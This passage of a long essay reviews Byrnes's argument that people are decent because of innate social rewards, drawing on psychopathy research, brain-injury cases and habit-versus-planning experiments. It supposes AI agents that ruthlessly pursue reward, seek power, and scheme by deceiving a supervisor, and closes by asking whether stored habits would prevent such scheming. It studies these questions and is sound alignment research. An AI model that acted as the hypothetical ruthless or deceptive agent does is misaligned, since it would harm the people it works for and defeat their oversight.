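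Pride also explains why people distrust unorthodox schemes. Most plans bring some approval from the first step, so when a plan doesn't, people suspect a hidden motive. Byrnes's example is "earning to give," or taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. He says most people assume that someone who does this just wants the money. He thinks it has become more common because a community now admires it. An AI without Approval Reward would not have this reluctance to take a step that everyone disapproved of.

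### Is approval rewarding in itself?

People might seek approval only because it brings other benefits. One commenter, who tips waiters in restaurants they will never visit again, suggested that such habits make sense in an unpredictable world because the waiter might one day save their life. If so, a clever enough AI might learn to behave well for the same reason.

Byrnes replies that a capable agent would drop such habits whenever they didn't benefit it, just as he sometimes leaves his boots at home in the snow now that he understands what they are for. People don't seem to do this consistently. For example, the deciders who gave up money to spare a stranger electric shocks knew their choices would stay secret.

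Byrnes argues that the desire for approval is innate because it appears early in life, its strength varies among people with similar upbringings, and most people can't stop caring what others think even when it makes no practical difference. These are everyday observations, not experiments. *Defining Social Reward* systematically reviews research on social reward in humans and animals. But even if approval acts as a reward for adults, they may have learned to want it, as they learned to want money.

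The psychologist Batson argues in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) that people who feel sympathy or tenderness for someone in need want to help that person as an end in itself. He and others had worked on this idea for 35 years. The motive he describes resembles Sympathy Reward more than Approval Reward, and it could be innate or learned.

Byrnes also guesses at why humans evolved such a drive, even though a perfect planner could work out when to please people without it. Humans often fail to act on what they know is good for them. People who can't feel pain, for instance, can be careless about injuries even though they understand the danger. Similarly, someone who enjoys being liked will probably keep more allies than someone who has to remember why allies are useful.

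### Too little intelligence or too many instincts

Some people who expect AI to be ruthless think humans are less ruthless because we aren't clever or reflective enough. The best argument for this is that people plan badly and often overlook chances to gain. But keeping all the money in a dictator game takes no cleverness. The theory would be more plausible if people became more selfish the longer they thought about such choices. Byrnes expects reflection to affect humans differently, because they use it to strengthen the desires they are proud of against urges they would rather not have.

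Many psychologists and philosophers instead believe that humans inherit a mental system specifically for norms. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes this system as leading people to learn the rules around them, obey them and punish those who don't, largely through fast, automatic processes. This theory is clearly better than Approval Reward at explaining punishment. A commenter under *Social drives 2* pointed out that Approval Reward couldn't get people to start punishing norm violations, because doing so wouldn't win anyone's approval if nobody did it yet. People also punish harmless offenses, such as wearing the wrong clothes.

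Byrnes answered that people first get angry with those who make their lives worse. Everyone then learns that getting angry at something shows you think it's bad, so people can win approval by getting angry at whatever their friends dislike. This is plausible but more roundabout than an inherited urge to punish. Byrnes's main objection to an inherited urge is that the system behind it would have to recognize rules in a cortex that he believes starts out blank, so the objection fails if he is wrong about the cortex.

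The two accounts differ little in what they imply for AI, because under both, programmers would have to give a machine something that people have through evolution.

### Concern that develops through learning

The forecast is weaker if concern for others develops through ordinary learning. Beren Millidge, whom Byrnes quotes in *Against empathy-by-default*, argues that empathy arises naturally in any brain that learns to predict rewards. "I am being hugged" and "my brother is being hugged" are similar ideas, so a brain that values the first will also give some value to the second. Evolution could then strengthen this tendency, or weaken it toward rivals.

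Byrnes agrees that this could happen briefly in early childhood, but expects the brain to correct it. Suppose a toddler's critic rates a hug at 6 and, because of the resemblance, rates seeing her brother hugged at 3. If his hug brings her no reward and her critic corrects a third of its error each time, the rating falls to 2, then 1.33, and is below 0.1 after nine hugs. With a Sympathy Reward of 2 for seeing him happy, the rating would settle at 2 instead. Byrnes compares this to tofu and feta, which look alike, but nobody goes on liking feta just because they like tofu. If some special mechanism prevented the correction, that mechanism would be the real explanation.

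A commenter replied that no special mechanism is needed if children depend on others for long enough. A small child whose parents are happy is more likely to be fed, so other people's happiness predicts reward. Byrnes doubts that the lesson would last. As a child he learned that he mustn't drive, but started driving as soon as he was old enough. He also gave up his childhood bedtime, religion and hobbies, and sees no reason why concern for others alone should have lasted.

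Shard theorists think past rewards build up many separate values. Their reply is stronger, because a dislike of theft can last if it keeps someone from ever discovering that theft is rewarding. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope says the way humans form values isn't that complex and relies on principles not very different from those of today's deep learning. If he is right, developers might be able to give an AI good values by carefully choosing its early experiences.

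This explanation works less well for small lies, which nearly everyone tells and often gets away with. If guilt came only from past punishments, it should fade with each successful lie.

A recent experiment gives some support to the idea that people can learn to care. According to USC Dornsife, psychologists there found that people cared more about someone after learning to associate that person's joy with rewards for themselves. The effect was subtle but lasted after the rewards stopped. Millidge's account depends on that persistence, and Byrnes's hug argument wouldn't predict it. But the finding also fits another part of Byrnes's theory, in which the brain comes to treat people as friends if good things happen around them. Everyone in the study presumably already had normal social drives, so we can't infer from the result what an agent without those drives would learn.

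### Culture and reason

Upbringing and culture determine which norms people follow. The psychologist Heyes argues in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* that they do much more. She rejects the view that humans genetically inherit mechanisms specialized for norms, and proposes an account based on cultural evolution that she says has better evidence. If culture can create the motive to follow norms as well as the norms themselves, raising an AI in a good culture might be enough to keep it from being ruthless.

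Byrnes agrees that culture provides the content of people's values, and says Approval Reward could make someone proud of being honest or proud of being ruthless. The disagreement is about why a child would adopt the culture. If a child doesn't care about a parent's disapproval, the parent has to use treats and punishments, which can teach the child only to avoid getting caught. It would be strong evidence against Byrnes's view if an agent with no social reward learned from its culture to follow norms and kept following them when it could safely stop.

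People also seem to reach moral conclusions by reasoning. Some decide that they have duties to distant strangers or animals, sometimes when everyone around them disagrees. If reasoning alone can lead to concern for others, a superintelligent AI should be especially capable of developing that concern, much as Thorstad expects. Byrnes thinks moral reasoning consists largely of trying out thoughts and noticing which ones feel right, and that they feel right mainly because of Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. On his view, an agent without those rewards could follow the same argument and not care about its conclusion. A case where argument alone made such an agent care would be evidence against this.

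### Should ruthlessness be the baseline?

A reader called topherhunt objected that Byrnes, by asking why people aren't ruthless, treats ruthlessness as the natural state of an intelligent mind and decency as an exception that needs explaining. Topherhunt argued that humans are the only example we have of human-level general intelligence, and most of them care about others, so a theory that predicts otherwise may be wrong. People also have many motives besides approval, including curiosity, playfulness and love of particular places. And the skills that would make an AI dangerous, such as understanding how people think and feel, are hard to separate from empathy in humans.

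Byrnes replied that people can understand others without caring about them. They use their understanding of others to outwit enemies, and they lock prison doors because they know that prisoners want to leave. Those who tortured heretics knew that their victims could feel it. He also said that about one person in a hundred is more or less a sociopath. Topherhunt came to accept that Byrnes's worry about reinforcement-learning agents was justified, but still thought that Byrnes hadn't defended his starting point.

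Topherhunt is right that the human example should count for a lot, but billions of decent people are weaker evidence than they seem because they all have much the same innate drives. Their example shows that a planning agent with a human reward function usually cares about others, but it is much weaker evidence about an agent rewarded for smiles or sales. Curiosity and playfulness may make an agent less single-minded, but they don't give it a reason to avoid harming people.

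According to Byrnes's theory, planning agents without social reward would be ruthless however well they understood people. The theory also predicts that people born with very weak social reward will understand others but care little about them, even after an ordinary upbringing.

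## Psychopathy and brain injury as natural experiments

Researchers can't switch off a child's social drives to see what kind of adult results, so they have to rely on natural experiments, in which people were born with a similar difference or acquired it in an accident. Psychopathy is the obvious candidate. In the comments under *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, a reader asked whether a very weak Approval Reward explains sociopaths' behavior. Byrnes replied that this was basically right, and that their Sympathy Reward is weak too.

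### Defining and counting psychopathy

Psychopathy is a type of personality disorder, and "sociopathy" is a looser everyday word for much the same thing. In the 1940s Hervey Cleckley described people who felt no remorse or shame and couldn't love, yet seemed normal, charming and intelligent. He thought some of them never committed a crime. Researchers now often measure psychopathy with Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R). An assessor interviews the person, checks their records and scores 20 items, for a total of 0 to 40. The usual cutoff for psychopathy is 30.

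Most of the items fall into two clusters. PsyPost (2018), reporting on brain scans of 57 male prisoners, describes one as egocentricity, deceitfulness and lack of empathy, and the other as impulsivity, irresponsibility and poor self-control. The callousness cluster has eight items worth up to 2 points each, so a person with full marks on those and zero on everything else would score only 16. Someone patient and self-controlled who cared about nobody would be the closest human match for a ruthless planning agent, but would score too low on the checklist to be classed as a psychopath.

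Byrnes puts sociopaths at about one person in a hundred and claims that the other 99 percent are intrinsically motivated to follow and enforce norms. We can check the first figure against *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021), which pools 15 studies with a total of 11,497 adults outside prisons and clinics. It also gives the prison figures from the PCL-R's manual for comparison.

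| Group and measure | Share with psychopathy |
|---|---|
| General population, all measures | 4.5% |
| General population, PCL-R or its short version | 1.2% |
| General population, other measures (mostly questionnaires) | 5.4% |
| Community samples, all measures | 1.9% |
| University students, all measures | 8.1% |
| Staff of companies and other organizations, all measures | 12.9% |
| Male prisoners in North America, PCL-R | 15.7% |
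| Female prisoners in North America, PCL-R | 10.3% |

Byrnes's 1 percent is close to the PCL-R estimate, but that estimate is uncertain. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0 to 3.7 percent, and it comes from only a few samples, including one of American managers and one that excluded men with antisocial personality disorder. *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* (Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues, 2022) later applied six definitions of psychopathy to 682 adults and found consistently low rates.

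The 99 percent figure is harder to defend. Most evidence suggests that psychopathy is an extreme of ordinary personality, not a separate kind of mind. A person who scores 20 is well below the cutoff but may still have weaker social drives than most people. None of these studies tested whether everyone else follows norms for their own sake.

The 12.9 percent figure, which people can cite to argue that business is full of psychopaths, comes from just three samples with 668 people in all. They were American managers, Australian purchasing staff and the employees of an Australian advertising agency, nearly half of whom had low-level jobs. Only the study of American managers used the PCL-R.

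### Understanding other people's pain

In 2013 Meffert and colleagues scanned the brains of adults with psychopathy, and of a comparison group, while they watched clips of a hand being hurt. The researchers also hurt the participants' own hands, to measure the overlap between the brain areas that responded to seeing pain and those that responded to feeling it. According to *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, a review, people with psychopathy showed less overlap than the comparison group when they simply watched. When the researchers told them to imagine what the person in the clip was feeling, the overlap was about the same in both groups.

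So these people may have an ability they don't use unless asked. Many earlier experiments couldn't have detected this. *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* points out that most of them only recorded people's spontaneous reactions to pictures or noises. A weak reaction in such a test could mean that someone can't respond, isn't paying attention or isn't motivated.

But brain activity that resembles one's own pain isn't the same as concern, and the review calls Meffert's interpretation somewhat speculative. Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, scanned 121 male prisoners, 37 of whom scored 30 or more on the PCL-R. They concluded that imagining another person in pain did not evoke empathy in the high scorers. The more callous and deceitful the prisoners were, the less their amygdala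 and insula, two areas involved in emotion, responded when they imagined someone else's pain. The two experiments give conflicting evidence on whether deliberate effort makes up the difference. Byrnes's theory could be true in either case, because it requires only that people can know about a pain that doesn't bother them.

Lindsey Drayton and colleagues at Yale tested whether prisoners register what another person sees, which is simpler than what that person feels. Neuroscience News' *Psychopaths’ Disregard for Others is Not Automatic* reports that they had inmates of maximum-security prisons play a computer game that included a figure dressed as an inmate. In the standard form of this task, the figure stands in a room with dots on the walls and sometimes sees fewer dots than the player does. Most people find it harder to report what they see when the figure sees something different, even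 when told to ignore the figure. Prisoners with strong psychopathic traits didn't show this interference, but they could accurately report what the figure saw when the researchers asked them to.

The prisoners who showed the least interference also tended to have more assault charges. This is a correlation, and it may not have much to do with other minds. *Spontaneous Perspective-Taking and Psychopathic Traits* notes that replacing the figure with an arrow has similar effects, so the interference may only show that something on the screen drew the player's attention to one side.

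The difference between understanding other people and caring about them is clearer in a study done outside prison. *The relationship between psychopathy and autism*, a systematic review, describes tests of 110 British adults with an average age of about 22. Those with more psychopathic traits shared other people's feelings less but were no worse at working out what others thought. Those with more autistic traits showed the opposite pattern. Participants rated their own traits, and few can have met a strict definition of psychopathy. Still, the result is what we would expect if understanding and sympathy depend on different things.

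This understanding isn't always intact, however. Psychopathic offenders have done as well overall as other people at judging what someone is thinking or feeling from a photograph of their eyes, but other prisoners with psychopathic traits were worse than average at working out when a person would feel fear, happiness or sadness. Reviewers also disagree about whether people with antisocial personality disorder, an overlapping diagnosis, lack empathy. One systematic review found no conclusive evidence that they do, while two other analyses had different results.

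### Damage in childhood and in adulthood

In 1999 neurologists in Iowa described two young adults with damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. One had been run over by a vehicle at 15 months, and the other had a tumor removed at three months. Both had normal intelligence and grew up in stable, middle-class homes with well-adjusted siblings. Yet they lied often, stole, assaulted people and neglected their own children, and neither showed any guilt. The one who was run over had hardly responded to punishment since she was three.

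When the neurologists asked them about moral dilemmas, the two reasoned mostly about how to avoid punishment, as 10-year-olds typically do. This sounds like an agent that has learned only not to get caught. But they also lacked factual knowledge about social situations, which Byrnes's theory doesn't predict. They could think of few ways to settle a quarrel and often missed what a social problem was about. People who suffer similar damage as adults can still answer such questions correctly. Perhaps the early injuries had damaged learning in general, or perhaps a child who doesn't care about other people pays less attention to them. An AI that had read a large part of what humans have written would not have this gap.

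Two patients can't establish much, so a later Iowa team led by Bradley Taber-Thomas and Erik Asp studied a larger group with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex. University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* (2014) describes how the patients answered yes or no to 50 imagined actions. Some of these actions broke a moral rule to benefit only the person answering, such as lying on a résumé or harming an annoying boss. Patients injured before the age of five approved of these self-serving actions most often, followed by those injured at school age. Patients injured as adults rarely approved of them, much like healthy people.

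When a lie would protect others from harm, the early-injury patients answered much like everyone else. They seemed to see that other people's welfare mattered, but gave it too little weight against their own interests. The researchers found the same selfish pattern in people with psychopathy.

They suggest that this brain region lets children learn from experience that selfish acts are unpleasant. A child who grabs a toy, for example, sees how the other child and a parent react. This fits Byrnes's account, since damage to the cortex could stop a child from learning this. But the results for adults also suggest that a scruple can outlast damage to the region that helped to form it. This gives some support to the view that good early experiences could leave an AI with lasting values. It doesn't show which rewards those experiences would need, because both patients injured in infancy had a good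 upbringing and still didn't develop scruples.

Answering a question about an imaginary boss is also different from making a real choice. In *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues had people choose between resting and making an effort to earn rewards, either for themselves or for someone else. The 25 patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex were less helpful than healthy people and patients with damage elsewhere. They also earned less.

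*Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others* (Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 28 such adults learned which of two symbols won points more often, 75 percent of the time rather than 25. The points were worth money to the player in some rounds, to a stranger in others, and to nobody in the rest. Compared with both control groups, the patients learned less well for the stranger than for nobody. But unlike healthy people, they also learned no better for themselves than for nobody. The damage had therefore weakened their self-interest too, which makes them a poor model of an agent that efficiently pursues its own reward.

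Most psychopaths have no such injury. Daniel Tranel, the senior researcher on the 2014 study, says their brains look entirely normal on ordinary scans, and he leaves open whether the cause is genetic, environmental or both. If childhood mistreatment causes much of psychopathy, psychopathy is weaker evidence that a missing innate drive produces ruthlessness, and upbringing may matter more than Byrnes thinks.

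### Psychopathic traits and leadership

If a lack of concern for others helped people gain power, we would expect to find many psychopaths in charge. Karen Landay, P. D. Harms and Marcus Credé examined this in a 2019 meta-analysis, which Landay and Harms summarize for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. They found that people with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become business leaders and slightly less effective at the job. The link with becoming a leader was much weaker than media accounts suggest, and it held for men. Women with such tendencies got lower ratings as leaders.

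Landay and Harms describe psychopathy in business as a mix of impulsivity, lack of empathy and boldness. Boldness can make a leader attractive and help with hard decisions, so the slight advantage could come from boldness alone. Employees strongly disliked leaders with psychopathic traits, but Medical Xpress (2018) reports that staff tend to look for another job rather than report an abusive boss.

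These results are a weak test of whether ruthless people seek power, since they concern who became a leader, not who tried to. Byrnes's theory also gives a reason to expect only a small effect. He thinks the desire for prestige comes mainly from Approval Reward and is very weak in one common type of sociopath, while the desire to dominate comes from a separate drive that varies among them. Someone without Approval Reward would have fewer scruples about how to gain power, but would also care less about the admiration that comes with it. These effects might nearly cancel out in people, but they wouldn't in an AI with no Approval Reward and a long-term goal for which power was useful.

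### Callousness without good planning

The people in these studies differ from a capable planning agent in more than their lack of concern for others. *The anatomy of empathy* lists impulsivity among the features of psychopathy, alongside callousness and lack of guilt. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) reviewed research on damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and found problems with decision-making, thinking about the future and recognizing emotions, as well as with empathy and moral judgment.

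The two Iowa patients injured in infancy show how much this matters. In one test they drew cards from four decks. In two of the decks, each card won $100, but every ten cards also brought $1,250 in losses, for a net loss of $250. In the other two, each card won $50 and every ten cards brought $250 in losses, for a net gain of $250. Healthy people learn to prefer the decks with the smaller prizes, but these patients kept choosing the $100 cards.

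They also did poorly outside the laboratory, where neither could hold a job or make realistic plans and both depended on their parents for money. Their aggression seemed impulsive, and their attempts to cover up what they had done were almost childlike. The Iowa neurologists had also studied more than 25 people injured as adults, who generally didn't steal or attack anyone and more often harmed themselves.

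Some of the harm that such people do may therefore come from failing to think ahead, not from a lack of concern. In that case, psychopathy makes the effects of weak social reward look worse than they are. But the studies could also understate those effects, because Drayton and Decety both recruited in prisons, where they would miss callous people who plan carefully and never get caught. Byrnes mentions a former boss, in his view a high-functioning sociopath, who now heads research at a major American university and sometimes holds government posts. This is only one man's opinion, but nearly all the experiments on psychopathy would miss such a person. A better test would compare equally callous people who differ in self-control, and would recruit them outside prison.

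## Habits in animal and human decision-making

The Iowa patients who couldn't make realistic plans are extreme cases, but nobody plans everything they do. Someone who has changed jobs may still drive toward the old office. A machine that learned by the brain's principles might also do most things out of habit, without working out what it would gain. Byrnes's forecast would then fit it badly, because the forecast is about agents that search for whatever scores best.

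### Pressing a lever for unwanted food

A rat that presses a lever for food may be following a plan or a habit, and the two look the same. The psychologists Adams and Dickinson developed the *outcome-devaluation test* to tell them apart. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the test. Experimenters train a hungry rat to press a lever for pellets. They then make the pellets unappealing, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it sick after it eats them. Then they put the rat back at the lever but deliver no pellets, so it can't learn anything new from pressing. The rat has a reason to press less only if it knows that the lever brings pellets and takes into account that it no longer wants them.

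After moderate training, rats press less for the spoiled food than for food they still want. After extensive training, they keep pressing.

A very simple program behaves like the overtrained rat. It stores one number for pressing the lever, Q, and after each press it moves that number toward the reward *r* that followed:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q)$$

Here α is the fraction of the error that the program corrects on each try. Suppose α is 0.2 and a pellet used to be worth 1, so Q has settled at 1. If pellets are now worth nothing, Q falls to 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and 0.41 over the next four tries. On the first of these, the program is as likely to press as before, because Q is still 1. A planner instead multiplies the chance that pressing brings a pellet by what a pellet is worth to it now, gets zero, and stops at once.

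Researchers call control by stored values *model-free*, because it uses no model of what an action leads to, and they call planned control *model-based*. Model-free control takes little computation, since the agent only has to look up the stored values of the available actions. In *Action, Outcome, and Value*, the psychologist Cushman (2013) compares choosing a mortgage with choosing a house. People can reason their way to the best mortgage because mortgages differ in only a few numbers, but houses differ in too many ways for anyone to work through all the consequences.

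### When planning gives way to habit

In 2005 Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that the brain relies on whichever system, planning or habit, is currently less uncertain about its estimates. According to *Caching mechanisms for habit formation in Active Inference*, this usually means planning early in learning and habit later. A planner can do a lot with little experience, because one walk down a street helps it evaluate every route that uses the street. Habits depend on stored values, which take many tries to become reliable.

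For example, suppose a planner's estimates are typically off by 0.3 however much it practices, because its model is imperfect. Suppose also that the error in a stored value is 1 divided by the square root of the number of tries. That error first falls below 0.3 on the 12th try, so the agent then switches from planning to habit. In a new situation, the count restarts and the agent goes back to planning.

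Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) measured the mixture in people in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*. Seventeen people played a game of 201 rounds, with two choices in each round. They first picked one of two Tibetan characters. Each character led to its own colored screen 70 percent of the time and to the other character's screen 30 percent of the time. On the screen they reached, they chose between two options, each with a slowly changing chance of paying money.

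Rounds with an unusual transition are the most informative. Suppose you pick the left character, which usually leads to the pink screen, but you land on the blue screen and win. Model-free control makes you more likely to pick left again, because picking left ended in a win. A planner would switch to the right character, because it usually leads to the blue screen.

The typical player gave planning 39 percent of the weight and stored values 61 percent, although individuals varied a lot. According to standard theory, a learning signal in the ventral striatum, an area deep in the brain, should reflect stored values alone. Brain scans showed that it also reflected planning, and more so in people whose choices relied more on planning. Daw and colleagues therefore doubted that the brain contains a separate model-free learner.

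The percentages may also overstate habit. Hare and Feher da Silva argue that people who plan with a wrong idea of the game can appear to rely partly on habit. When the two researchers explained the game in more detail in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020), people planned nearly all their choices and showed little if any simple model-free influence. In an early version of this work, *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* (2018), 21 people were told a story about magic carpets and 24 were told one about spaceships. Each story gave a reason for the game's unusual transitions.

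Other experiments still find a mixture of planning and habit. In *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, a study of alcohol use disorder, participants gave planning an average weight of 0.63. But if better instructions can change the weight this much, it isn't a fixed property of the brain. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) tested whether people learn when to plan and concluded that the demands of the environment guide them. A very capable AI would seldom be confused by a game this simple, so human results probably overstate how habitual such an AI would look.

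### Trying to create habits in people

Researchers can use practice to turn rats' plans into habits. De Wit and colleagues tried to do the same in people five times between 2011 and 2016, and failed each time. These failures weaken the case that practice turns people's plans into habits.

| What people did | Number of people | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed pedals to avoid electric shocks | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
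| Pressed pedals to avoid unpleasant noises | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Pressed keys to win points | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| Pressed buttons for snacks, first attempt | 64 | about 1,900 presses | about 8,600 presses |
| Pressed buttons for snacks, second attempt | 51 | about 2,100 presses | about 11,400 presses |

In the shock experiment, the team disconnected the electrodes on one wrist after training and told participants they had done so. Responses to the signal for that wrist then fell by 74 percent on average, whereas people acting out of habit would have kept pressing the pedal. Responses for the other wrist hardly changed, and longer training didn't make people significantly less flexible.

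The snack experiments copied the one study that had succeeded, by Tricomi and colleagues in 2009. In the second attempt, people ate popcorn or M&Ms until they wanted no more, then went back to pressing the buttons. Those who had trained for three days reduced their pressing for the unwanted snack as much as those who had trained for one. But the three-day group reported pressing with less conscious effort, so an action can come to feel automatic and still respond to what a person wants.

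De Wit and colleagues don't conclude that people have no habits. In every experiment people made some responses for things they no longer wanted, and training them for longer might have had an effect. Three of the experiments also had people choose between a left and a right response, and rats with a choice of responses stay flexible even after extensive training.

Later researchers have had more success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a phone game in which longer training made people less responsive to devaluation. The most engaged players were more likely to stay flexible, even though they had trained more and won more rewards. Model-free learning was also associated with flexible behavior in this study rather than with habit, so the two-step game and the devaluation test may not measure the same thing. *Naturally disengaging control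 to reveal habits* reports inflexible responses after about an hour of training, but the team had to exclude around half the participants in one version and 30 percent in another.

Everyday habits exist, but these experiments make it doubtful that habit stays in control when a person is paying attention and has a clear reason to act differently.

### Repetition without reward

The overtrained program would eventually stop pressing, because each worthless pellet lowers Q. A habit could last longer if the brain strengthened any action it repeated often, whether or not the action was rewarded. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara et al., 2025) found such a process in mice. The mice heard a cluster of tones and had to go left or right depending on whether the tones were mostly low or high. They got a reward for choosing correctly.

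In the ventral striatum, the chemical messenger dopamine behaved like the surprise δ in actor-critic learning, rising when a reward was better than expected. In the tail of the striatum, farther back, dopamine tracked how surprising an action was. It rose when the mouse moved toward the side opposite the recording site, and it rose less as the movement became a more predictable response to the sound. When the team replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the same movement produced a larger signal. Unexpectedly large or small rewards did not significantly change the signal.

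When the team artificially released dopamine there as a mouse chose, the mouse gradually became more likely to make that choice. A simplified version of the rule for the strength *h* of a repeated action is

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,(1 - h)$$

This formula has no reward term. If *h* is 0.8 and α is again 0.2, four more repetitions raise *h* to 0.92, even if none of them is rewarded. Over the same four unrewarded repetitions, the stored value Q would fall by more than half.

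But repetition alone can't teach an animal which action is correct. In a computer model, Greenstreet and colleagues showed that a learner with only the repetition signal kept choosing left and right at random, because it repeated what it had already done. A learner with only the reward signal mastered the task, and one with both signals mastered it faster. Reward selects the action first and repetition then makes it a habit, which fits the results in mice. Switching off cells in the tail of the striatum had no significant effect early in training, and had a consistent effect only once the mice were choosing correctly more than 65 percent of the time.

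This would protect honesty in a way that a stored value would not. An office assistant with a repetition habit of telling the truth wouldn't lose the habit just because honesty stopped being rewarded. It could lose the habit by lying, though, since the first lie would be a surprising action and would strengthen lying more than any later lie would.

### Habits that choose goals

*Hierarchical Action Control* argues that habit and planning collaborate as well as compete, whereas it says most researchers have thought of them as competitors. For example, habit could choose a goal and planning could find a way to reach it. *Habitual control of goal selection in humans* (2015), by Fiery Cushman and Adam Morris, describes this arrangement mathematically and reports an experiment in which people used it without prompting.

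A year later, the woman who was new to her part of town sets off for the noodle bar at noon without considering the supermarket. If roadworks block the street, she works out another route at once, which requires a model of the town. But if the noodle bar has changed hands and the food is now bad, she may still plan her way around the roadworks to a lunch she won't enjoy, because she chooses the destination out of habit even though she plans the route.

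Habits can also govern thinking. Cushman describes evidence that model-free learning helps determine which ideas enter and leave working memory, so the actions it reinforces include mental ones. *Habits of thought* (Morris, 2022) studies people who keep doing things they know are no longer good for them.

So we can't assume that an agent with many habits does little planning, because it may still plan as much as before to reach goals it no longer examines.

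### Stored aversions to harmful acts

Cushman thinks the same division explains some odd features of human morality. Someone might tell George the truth because lying is wrong, or because deceiving George would eventually hurt him. The first reason attaches a value to the act, as model-free learning does, and the second comes from predicting consequences.

Cushman and other researchers asked people to perform pretend harm, such as firing a fake gun at someone or hitting a plastic baby doll against a table. The participants knew nobody would get hurt, but their blood vessels still narrowed, a bodily sign of aversion. The vessels narrowed more than when participants watched someone else do the same thing or made similar movements that didn't mimic harm. If the reaction came only from imagining an injury, watching should have produced it just as strongly.

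A later series of studies asked people how upset they would feel about stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, and about seeing a football player break his leg. People who were more upset by the idea of the pretend stabbing and similar acts were also more likely to say it is wrong to sacrifice one person to save several, even when they answered the two sets of questions two years apart. How upset they felt about seeing real injuries predicted this judgment weakly or not at all.

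*Models of morality* (Crockett, 2013) applies the idea to a well-known dilemma. A runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and only the body of a large man on a footbridge can stop it. People are much less willing to push him off than to flip a switch that drops him through a trapdoor, although he dies and the five live in both cases. Crockett suggests that people have learned to avoid pushing others because it has led to bad results in the past, whereas flipping a switch has not. Children who push and hit see others cry and get punished, and adults warn them against it.

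Crockett adds a third influence, a reflex to hold back from anything that seems likely to end badly. It may act during planning, by making people abandon a train of thought when they reach something awful. Suppose each life counts as 1. If the man's death is what stops the trolley, a planner that breaks off at his death never gets to the five lives saved, so the plan seems worth nothing. If the man is merely standing on a side track, his death and the rescue lie on separate branches of the plan. The planner can drop the first branch and keep the second, so the plan seems worth 5. This could explain why people object more to harm as a means than to harm as a side effect.

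Cushman offers another explanation. People may have learned that things go badly whenever they adopt the goal "harm a person," so they dislike that step in a plan regardless of what it would lead to.

Both accounts need something that makes hurting others unpleasant to begin with, which in Byrnes's theory is social reward. Cushman cites the psychologist James Blair's similar view of psychopathy, which holds that most children come to dislike hitting and deceit because other people's distress is unpleasant to them. Psychopaths react less to others' distress and are worse at learning to avoid actions with bad results, both of which make it harder for them to acquire this dislike.

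In *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* (2020), Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues compared how people learn to protect themselves and others. They used a version of the two-step game in which the outcomes were painful shocks, either for the player or for a stranger. The final analysis included 36 people, who made 272 choices each. They gave planning a weight of 0.55 when protecting themselves and 0.45 when protecting the stranger. The weights differed because people were quicker to abandon a choice that had just hurt the stranger than one that had just hurt themselves, even when an unusual transition had led to the shock.

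People might have made less effort when choosing for someone else. Lockwood and colleagues think this unlikely but don't rule it out, because players took as long over the stranger's choices as over their own and treated the two alike after rounds without a shock. The difference between the two kinds of choice is also modest, and the doubts about whether players understood the game apply here too, although the team's model fit both kinds equally well.

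The players who most strongly rejected harming innocent people for a greater good were also the most model-free when protecting the stranger, as Cushman and Crockett would expect. But when judging harmful acts, players who learned in a more model-free way paid more attention to how much the victim suffered, not to how unpleasant the act would be to perform, which fits Cushman and Crockett's view less well. The game may have measured a quick reaction to having just hurt somebody rather than a scruple held since childhood.

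### A lie with two values

Suppose someone could gain from a lie. By planning, they rate it at +0.6, with the truth at zero. Their stored aversion to lying rates it at −1. If planning has a weight *w* and the stored value has the rest, they are more likely to lie than not when

$$0.6w - (1 - w) > 0$$

which requires *w* to be above 0.625. A person who gave planning half the weight would rate the lie at −0.2 and usually tell the truth, even though they had worked out that lying would pay.

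Researchers have measured weights on both sides of this line. At 0.45, as in the choices for a stranger, the lie scores −0.28, and at 0.63, the average in the alcohol study, it scores just above zero. These numbers come from games about money and shocks, so they are not a sound basis for predicting who will lie, but they show that a stored aversion can strongly influence a choice without fully controlling it.

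Crockett notes that models of this kind usually turn the total score into a probability. In a common version, the chance of lying is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta V}}$$

where V is the total score and β measures how consistently the person picks the better-scoring option. With V at −0.2 and β at 5, the person still lies 27 percent of the time.

A large enough reward outweighs the aversion here too. If planning assigned the lie a value of +6, the agent would lie whenever planning had more than one seventh (about 14 percent) of the weight.

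### Would habits prevent scheming?

An agent with many such habits wouldn't scheme to get everything it values. Consider an office assistant that has answered its supervisor honestly 10,000 times. When she asks another question, it answers truthfully out of habit, without comparing honesty with the alternatives. If it considers a plan that begins with deceiving her, a stored aversion could make it drop the plan before working out how many smiles the deception would bring. It would still like smiles, but it wouldn't spend each day looking for new ways to get them.

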